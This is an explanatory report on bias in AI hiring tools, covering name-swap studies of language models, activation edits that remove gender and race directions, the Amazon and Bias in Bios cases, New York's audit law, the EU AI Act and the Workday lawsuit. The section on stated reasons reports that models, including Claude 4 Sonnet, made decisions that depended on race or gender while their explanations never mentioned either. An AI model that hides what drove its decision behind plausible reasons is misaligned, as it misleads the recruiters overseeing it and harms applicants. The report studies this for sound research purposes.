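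*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow requests), using ten matched pairs. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates, across 177 occupations. A regression estimated how much being a woman increased a candidate's chance of selection, with other characteristics held constant. The coefficient was 0.025 before instruction tuning, and the tuning added 0.124. The prompts and task format were the same, so post-training must have caused the increase.

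This supports half of the usual explanation. Post-training greatly strengthens the preference for women, but these models already leaned slightly towards women before it, so there was no preference for men to overcorrect. The results for other groups complicate the explanation further. These coefficients come from the full set of nine pretrained and 20 tuned models:

| Candidate | Before tuning | After tuning | Ratio |
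|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.025 | +0.136 | 5.5 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.094 | 4.9 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.072 | 2.1 |

If post-training simply pushed models to favour disadvantaged groups, the penalty for disabled candidates should have shrunk. It doubled instead.

Another possibility is that post-training makes models answer more consistently. A pretrained model has learned to continue text rather than follow instructions, so it may give many answers almost at random. If half its answers were random, every coefficient would be half as large as in a model that always answered properly. Removing that randomness would explain the doubling for disability, but it would raise the coefficient for women only from 0.025 to about 0.05, well short of 0.136. Some part of post-training therefore probably strengthens preferences about gender and race in particular.

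*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares stages of post-training, although it tests stories about workers, not hiring. When a prompt left a worker's gender open, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times those of the pretrained model after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. If the pretrained model wrote about a woman 40% of the time, the final model would do so 68% of the time.

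The odds also rose in the last stage of post-training, which usually rewards things unrelated to fairness, such as correct solutions to maths problems. Deliberate efforts to make models fair are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. Post-training raised the number of women across occupations without removing the pretrained model's stereotypes about which occupations women hold.

### Does the prompt give the test away?

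A prompt with two similar CVs, one from a man and one from a woman, looks like a test of bias. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a prompt puts them at risk of giving a biased answer. If so, the experiments could be partly causing the preference for women, which might be weaker in real screening.

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) tested several kinds of task with prompts that made the focus on gender more or less obvious. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues' summary, even minimal changes often shifted or reversed the measured bias. Similarly, Rozado found that adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen from 56.9% to 58.9%.

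But the obviousness of a test cannot be the only reason models favour women, because Gao and colleagues' prompt shows one candidate and doesn't mention fairness, and most of their models still favoured women. Comparing models before and after post-training doesn't settle how much obviousness contributes, because post-training may teach models to react to obvious tests. Researchers could find out by giving both versions of each model an obvious test and a disguised one. If the tuned models favoured women only in the obvious test, the problem would lie mostly in the experiments.

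### Forced choices and strict thresholds

The size of the gap depends on the format of the task. When Rozado asked the same models to score each CV separately, women scored negligibly higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference. When a model must choose between two similar CVs, even a tiny preference can decide the outcome. Suppose one CV is clearly better in 80 of 100 pairs and the model picks it whatever the name. If the names are swapped evenly, it picks 40 women and 40 men. If it then picks the woman in 17 of the other 20 pairs, women win 57 of the 100, almost exactly Rozado's result.

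The forced-choice format does not explain why the models favored women, since it would magnify a preference for men just as much. But because of that format, Rozado's 56.9% is closer to what might happen at the end of a search, when an employer asks a model to choose between two equally good finalists. It does not measure the advantage women would have across a whole pool of applicants.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés along with a description of the company's culture from its careers page, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, or both. The models had shown almost no bias with simple prompts, but with these details added, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, always in favour of women over men and Black candidates over white ones. The gender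 gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, since these might have caused the preference, and the gaps stayed about the same. They also found gaps in the same direction with material from General Motors and the software company Palantir.

Part of the effect may come from tougher standards. With the simple prompts, Mistral's model accepted 87% of candidates and Google's Gemma-2 accepted 95%, so few candidates can have been near the threshold. With the realistic details, the acceptance rates fell to 40% and 80%. Mistral's racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points, the largest increase among the four models with downloadable weights. An audit in which almost everyone passes can therefore miss a bias that appears when the employer rejects more candidates.

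### Asking models to be fair

Telling a model not to consider gender does not always prevent bias. Earlier studies had found that such instructions worked, and Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for simple prompts, but the prompts that produced gaps of up to 12 points also included such instructions. The researchers tried four versions of the instruction, from a one-line reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. One explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

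Hoffstedde and colleagues told their five models, in Japanese, to ignore the candidate's name and not to infer gender from it. Women's advantage fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Gerszberg and colleagues tried adding a sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion to the prompt and, separately, asking for reasons. Neither reliably reduced bias, but asking for reasons cut the models' hiring rate by between 15% and 40%, depending on the prompt and the names.

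Removing the name is more effective, but the evidence for it is partly circular. When Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program to replace each name with a placeholder, women's advantage almost disappeared. The résumés differed only in the name, and the researchers acknowledge that replacing it made the man's and the woman's prompts identical, so no real gender effect was possible. Actual résumés contain other clues to gender, and Parasurama and Sedoc's models could usually tell a woman's résumé from a man's with the names removed.

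Karvonen and Marks demonstrated the problem for race. When they added membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names, the models favoured members from historically Black colleges. They did not test a women's college, which might have a similar effect for gender. The placeholder also caused a practical problem in the Japanese study, where GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés that contained it.

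### Editing the model's representation of gender

Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the models' internal calculations. As a language model processes a text, each layer represents each word or part of a word as a vector. They recorded these vectors for texts about men and texts about women, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the result to get a gender direction u of length 1. Whenever the model processed a résumé, they edited every vector v:

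v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The product v · u measures how far the vector points in the gender direction. The constant b is the midpoint between the average values of v · u for men and women. If the average is 7 for women and 5 for men, b is 6. A vector with a value of 7.5 loses 1.5 in that direction and one with 4.8 gains 1.2, so both end up at 6. The rest of each vector stays the same.

INLP, the method by Ravfogel and colleagues, sets the value to zero instead. This made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers, perhaps because zero was far from their usual values. Moving to the midpoint is a smaller change. The researchers made the same edit for race.

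In four downloadable models, the edits reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting and usually to less than 1. They also reduced the bias caused by college names, although the directions came from a separate set of artificial examples. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edits also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With realistic prompts, the smaller Gemma-3 model's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower one would lift the average by only 6 points. The edits must also have changed how strict the models were, so an employer would need to check the quality of its shortlists again.

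This method requires access to the model's internal vectors. Employers who rent a model such as Claude or GPT over the internet lack that access, so only the developer could make the edit for them.

### Stated reasons do not mention gender

Employers may not be able to detect bias by asking a model to explain its decisions. Karvonen and Marks searched three models' explanations, first by keyword and then with another language model, in settings where the models' decisions were significantly biased. They found no mention of race or gender.

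They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one setting, its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates and for women. For 63 résumés, the decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but the model's reasoning never acknowledged either.

In one published example, a language model evaluated the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. For Williams, the output recommended an interview and described the candidate's IT skills from government and military work as transferable. For Baker, it recommended rejection and listed the military background and an outdated résumé format as weaknesses. The names differ in both race and gender, so the example cannot show which one mattered. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so a recruiter who saw only one would have no reason to suspect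 an inconsistency.

### From name swaps to real hiring

Name-swap tests are good at showing that a name changed a model's decision, but the decisions in these studies are simpler than real ones. Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, turned off reasoning in the newer OpenAI models and described the job only by its title. Models that reason at length might behave differently. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, asking for brief reasoning removed the bias, but it returned when they told the models to be highly selective.

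The candidates are mostly artificial too. Language models wrote Rozado's CVs, and one converted the Japanese study's American résumés into Japanese. This does not invalidate the measured gap, because each comparison uses the same text under two names. But name swaps miss bias that comes from proxies for gender, so a model could favour women's names and still put women at a disadvantage overall. To test for this, researchers would need real applications and some measure of who was suitable.

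Chance also affects a single decision more than gender does. When Hoffstedde and colleagues submitted identical prompts twice, 17% of the pairs received different scores, even with the temperature at zero. The standard deviation of these differences was 0.57 points, more than three times women's average advantage. The gender bias would be hard to notice in one application but could add up over thousands.

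None of these tests involved a recruiter, who could correct a model's preference or pass it on. In an experiment that Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite, 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Nobody has yet published a similar experiment with a language model that favours women, or a name-swap test of the strongest models released in the second half of 2026. The newest model in Gao and colleagues' comparison dates from April.

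## The cases as evidence in research, policy and court

The Amazon report and "Bias in Bios" are older than most of the chat models that researchers now test, but people still cite both in arguments about hiring software. People can use them to argue that such software can be biased, that it usually is, or that employers would do better without it, but the cases support some of these claims much better than others.

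### Four claims a case can support

The easiest claim to prove is that software can treat men and women differently even though nobody told it to, because one well-documented case is enough. Explaining how this happens requires an experiment or access to the system, since biased labels, too few examples and a badly chosen target can all produce the same penalty. To say how common the failure is, researchers need a sample of systems that they chose without knowing the results. To say that software is worse than recruiters, they need to know how recruiters would have treated the same applicants.

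The Amazon report is good evidence that the failure is possible, since several insiders described the penalty and the company did not deny it. But nobody outside Amazon can rerun the models, so the evidence will not improve unless someone releases more. Dastin does not state what label the models learned to predict, so the cause is uncertain. He also does not indicate how common such failures are, even among Amazon's 500 models, or compare the models with Amazon's recruiters.

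Anyone can repeat the "Bias in Bios" experiment, which makes it stronger evidence than the Amazon case, but it shows only that a program can fail to recognise women's occupations, not that it can underrate women as candidates. Swapping the pronouns in biographies proved that they influenced some predictions, but the gaps that remained after explicit gender indicators were removed have at least two possible explanations. The pattern held across 28 occupations and three classifiers, but the same researchers trained all three on the same biographies, so the results are weak evidence of how often employers' systems have the problem.

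The original study also had no human benchmark. Peng and colleagues (2022) supplied one in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, asking people to identify occupations from a recreated set of the biographies, with and without a classifier's help. Some classifiers reduced the bias in people's answers and others increased it. Whether a classifier is worse than a human therefore depends on the classifier, even for this simple task.

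"Bias in Bios" can't be used as a measurement of the bias in Amazon's tool, because the texts, labels and tasks differ. The study does make the anonymous account of Amazon's tool easier to believe, since "women" was a leading proxy for gender in the biographies too.

For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues examined what 18 vendors of screening tests disclosed about how they built their products, validated them and checked them for bias. Such a review can show what vendors claim to do, but not how often their products disadvantage women. In the survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris and colleagues complain that most work presents algorithms as either replacing biased recruiters or automating discrimination. They consider it an open question whether algorithmic hiring can be less biased than the older methods, and which kinds can.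 Experiments such as Cowgill's have answered that question for a few employers.

### How the Amazon story changes in the retelling

Many readers know the Amazon case only from summaries. The campaign group Privacy International lists it among its examples of harmful technology, under the title *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. The technology magazine ITPro has retold it at least twice when covering a lawsuit against the software company Workday, in *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* and in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, published after a ruling in June 2026.

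| | Dastin's account | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone; Amazon denied that they used the tool to evaluate anyone | Amazon used the tool to review résumés and select candidates (Privacy International) |
| Training data | Résumés sent to Amazon over ten years | Amazon's hiring decisions over ten years (Privacy International); a decade of "hiring data" (ITPro, on the original lawsuit) |
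| Penalty | Lower scores for résumés with "women's" and for graduates of two women's colleges | The system methodically filtered out women's CVs (ITPro, on the 2026 ruling) |
| End | Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 after executives lost hope | Amazon could not rule out other discrimination (Privacy International); it was "forced to pull" the tool in 2018 (ITPro, on the 2026 ruling) |

Each of these changes turns the case into evidence for a stronger claim. If Amazon used the tool to select candidates, real women probably lost interviews. If the models learned from hiring decisions, the bias came from the company's own recruiters. If the software filtered out women's CVs, the penalty excluded candidates and applied to all women, not only to those whose résumés contained certain words. Privacy International and ITPro's later article also omit that the results were almost random, which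 makes bias look like the only reason for ending the project.

This is partly due to how the original article was written. Dastin opened by saying that the recruiting engine "did not like women" and wrote that the system had in effect taught itself to prefer men. The details that limit the claim come later, and a three-sentence summary has little room for them.

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a set of non-binding principles, made similar changes. It cites Dastin's article when describing a hiring tool that learned the features of a company's mostly male employees and rejected women. The article mentions résumés, not employees, and does not report any rejections. The *Blueprint* used the example to argue that developers should test their systems for discrimination, and the accurate version would have supported that argument just as well.

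### Is one case enough?

Critics can fairly object that Amazon's models are a poor guide to hiring software in general. The team built them more than ten years ago, with methods few developers would choose now, and abandoned them. The case also became public because the project went wrong. Journalists have no scandal to report when a company's screening software treats men and women alike, and companies with biased software have good reason not to disclose it.

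A single leak is weak evidence of how common biased models are. Suppose 1,000 companies each build a hiring model. If 5% of the models penalise women, and journalists learn of 2% of those, the expected number of stories is one. If 50% penalise women, and journalists learn of 0.2% of those, the expected number is also one. A reader who sees one story cannot tell which case is true, although biased models are ten times as common in the second.

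Before 2018, a vendor could argue that software cannot discriminate by gender if it never receives an applicant's gender. The defence of citing the Amazon case is that one counterexample, however old or untypical, is enough to refute that argument. "Bias in Bios" then demonstrated the same point without relying on anonymous sources.

Both sides are right about different claims, and the evidence needed depends on the policy being justified. Requiring employers to test their software is reasonable once a failure is known to be possible and harmful, since the tests will show how common it is. Justifying a ban would require evidence that applicants fare worse with the software than without it, which neither case provides.

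### Bias in Bios as a standard test

Researchers use "Bias in Bios" mainly as a test set, and have used it to test many methods of removing gender information, including INLP, LEACE and SHIFT. The dataset is public and large, its labels are fairly reliable, and it concerns work. Real job applications with trustworthy labels would be better, but employers rarely release them.

Researchers have used several versions of the dataset, which makes their results harder to compare. Some keep all 28 occupations, Lin and colleagues used a reduced version, and Marks and colleagues used only professors and nurses. The language models also differ, and some start with much larger gaps than others, so a bigger reduction in the gap in one study does not prove that its method is better.

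In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how such tests become standard. They narrowed 137 candidate datasets to 16, selecting partly for practical relevance, as shown by citations or real-world use. Citations show that researchers find a dataset convenient, but not that a model which does well on it will treat job applicants fairly.

Zhang and colleagues sort the datasets into two families. Counterfactual datasets contain nearly identical texts that differ in a detail such as a pronoun, while prompt-based ones have the model complete a text or answer a question. "Bias in Bios" fits neither well in its original form, because it compares biographies of different people. This lets it reveal the effect of proxies, which is its main advantage over name-swap tests. But its biographies are natural text, which Zhang and colleagues say already contains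 society's biases, so it is hard to separate the model's bias from the data's.

Language models may have already seen the biographies they are tested on, because the biographies come from Common Crawl, a web archive that developers commonly use for training. The training text may include the first sentence of each biography, which the researchers removed from the test because it names the occupation. If a model recalled some occupations instead of inferring them, its measured accuracy and gender gaps would both be misleading. The 2019 classifiers could not have had this problem, because they learned occupations only from the training portion of the dataset.

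### New York City's Local Law 144

Public audits could provide evidence of how often such bias occurs, which both cases lack. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires audits of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test the software every year, and employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using the software.

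The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the software selects people, the calculation uses ordinary selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate:

scoring rate = share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest scoring rate of any group

The median is often far from the score an applicant needs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. The published audit would correctly report 1.0 but would not show the disparity that matters to applicants. Pooling several jobs can also hide disparities, as it did at pymetrics.

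Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. It also does not require anyone to measure whether suitable women pass as often as suitable men.

Few audits are available. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under its definition. An employer with a poor result has a reason to conclude that the law does not cover its software, so the published audits are not a random sample.

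Employers who break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the city was doing little to enforce the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three quarters of their calls about such software were misrouted. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Enforcement that relies on complaints is unlikely to work well when applicants seldom know that software has assessed them.

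### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Developers will have to examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants about it.

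These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems.

Unlike Local Law 144, the Act does not specify how to measure bias. A developer must look for bias and address it, but can choose between impact ratios, true positive rates and other measures. The same system can be biased by one measure and unbiased by another.

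Neither law names Amazon or "Bias in Bios". The Act's preamble does include the lesson usually drawn from the Amazon case, that hiring systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, for example against women. The word "may" expresses only a possibility, but that is enough for lawmakers to justify a duty to test.

Some US states are concentrating on liability. According to Mills, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. The law doesn't settle when the software vendor is also liable, the main legal question in the lawsuit against Workday.

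### Mobley v. Workday, 2023 to 2026

In 2018, critics of hiring software acknowledged to Dastin that suing an employer over it could be extremely difficult, because candidates might never learn that the employer had used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, inferred its use from the pattern of his rejections. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in federal court in San Francisco.

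The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records the early rulings. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it. In July 2024 she rejected his claim of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims proceed. She found it plausible that the software had rejected him because of something other than his qualifications, given the number of rejections, their timing (some came outside business hours and within an hour of the application) and the allegation that Workday's AI relied on biased training data.

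A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the factual allegations are true, so the plaintiffs' theory of biased training data only had to be plausible. At trial, they would have to prove that Workday's tools caused unequal outcomes. Even if Workday then justified the tools as job-related, the plaintiffs could still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would have worked as well.

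The number of rejections is weak evidence by itself. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, gives the plaintiffs' 2024 figures of over 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and over 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. At that rate, someone who applied for 100 jobs would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offer. If the chance of an offer were 3% per application, which is quite possible for sought-after jobs, that would rise to 1 in 21. The speed of the rejections is better evidence that software was involved, although a fixed rule set by the employer could reject applicants just as quickly.

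The court distinguishes such rules from Workday's own AI, using a comparison that Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not responsible. Workday might be, because its tools allegedly reject some candidates and recommend others, as a recruiter working for the employer would.

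In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, calling the system's effect on them "the critical issue". More than 15,000 people have since joined.

The plaintiffs in the Workday case asked in November 2025 to add a sex discrimination claim under federal and Californian law, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). The court allowed the amendment, and the claim became part of the lawsuit in 2026.

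On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on Workday's latest motion to dismiss. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. According to Maatman and colleagues, she also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable under that law only if its customers were. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the plaintiffs say Workday discriminated against groups including Black applicants, women and people over 40. Workday called the claims false and said its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not protected traits.

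The plaintiffs did not ask the court to certify their classes until 14 September, so ITPro was wrong to report this ruling as a decision that a class action would go ahead. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November, along with a motion to split the age group into individual lawsuits. The court will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

### Do Workday's tools learn from existing staff?

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces to identify desirable applicants, and that this can reproduce existing biases. Workday disputes this, as BIN 1230 reports. Mobley had already argued in the 2025 motion on the age claim that the tools' design reflected employers' biases, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

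Goodman and others drew this theory from the Amazon case. Some hiring software, such as pymetrics's, does work this way, but neither that software nor Amazon's is evidence about Workday.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises Workday's description of the three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job's requirements, and Fetch finds past applicants whom recruiters might want to reconsider. Workday says two different companies built them and trained them on different data. Comparing a résumé with a job posting need not involve records of current staff, but it could still put women at a disadvantage, for example if they listed fewer skills than men for the same work.

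If the tools learn from existing staff, the court's spreadsheet comparison becomes harder to apply. A company whose engineers are mostly men may never choose a criterion that favours men, but a model trained on those engineers could learn one. The vendor's software would then have turned a preference from the employer's past into a rule. Lin has deferred deciding whether employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms cause any disparity.

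A tool that considers only qualifications, as Workday says its technology does, can still use proxies. A college can be both a qualification and a proxy, as in the Amazon case. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. The June ruling also let the plaintiffs argue that gaps in employment can be a proxy for illness. Parental leave creates similar gaps, so a tool that penalised gaps could also disadvantage women, although the ruling concerned only disability.

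### The evidence about women

To represent women as a class, the plaintiffs need to show that a common practice affected them. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, largely because local managers had decided their pay and promotions. An algorithm that many employers share could be the common practice that was missing in that case. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues in its opposition that the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that the customers' recruiters decide whom to reject.

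Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. These descriptions of the expert come from the opposing side. BIN 1230's and Bot Mutiny's reports on the filings give no selection rates for women, so they do not show how large a difference the plaintiffs claim.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a reasonable objection to blaming the software for every rejection, but it does not show that the features have no effect on women as a group. Suppose that employers without the feature advance 20% of men and 18% of women, and employers with it advance 20% of men and 14% of women. The impact ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.7, but a woman who applies to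 one employer of each kind still has a 71% chance of being rejected by both, so most women would report the same outcome from both.

A useful test would compare men's and women's selection rates with the feature on and off, preferably at the same employers before and after they switched it on. The applicant data needed for this belongs to Workday's customers. Strydom reports that the court refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand it over, and found in July that Workday cannot freely access it. The court also ruled that Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match are privileged, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice.

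Workday has published one test, summarised in *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*. At Workday's request, the consulting firm Secretariat analysed Spotlight, which grades applicants from A to D. Secretariat compared the grades of different groups among people who had applied to Workday itself for jobs in the New York City area between September 2025 and February 2026, and found no evidence of disparate impact. The analysis covered only the five job profiles with the most applications and left out people who had not stated their gender or race. Workday cautions that results may differ for other employers because their jobs, applicants and settings are different. The test is therefore some evidence in the tool's favour at one employer, but little evidence about the hundreds of others in the lawsuit.

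No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate against women or any other group. The hearing in March will concern whether applicants can sue together, and a decision for either side would not settle whether the tools discriminate.
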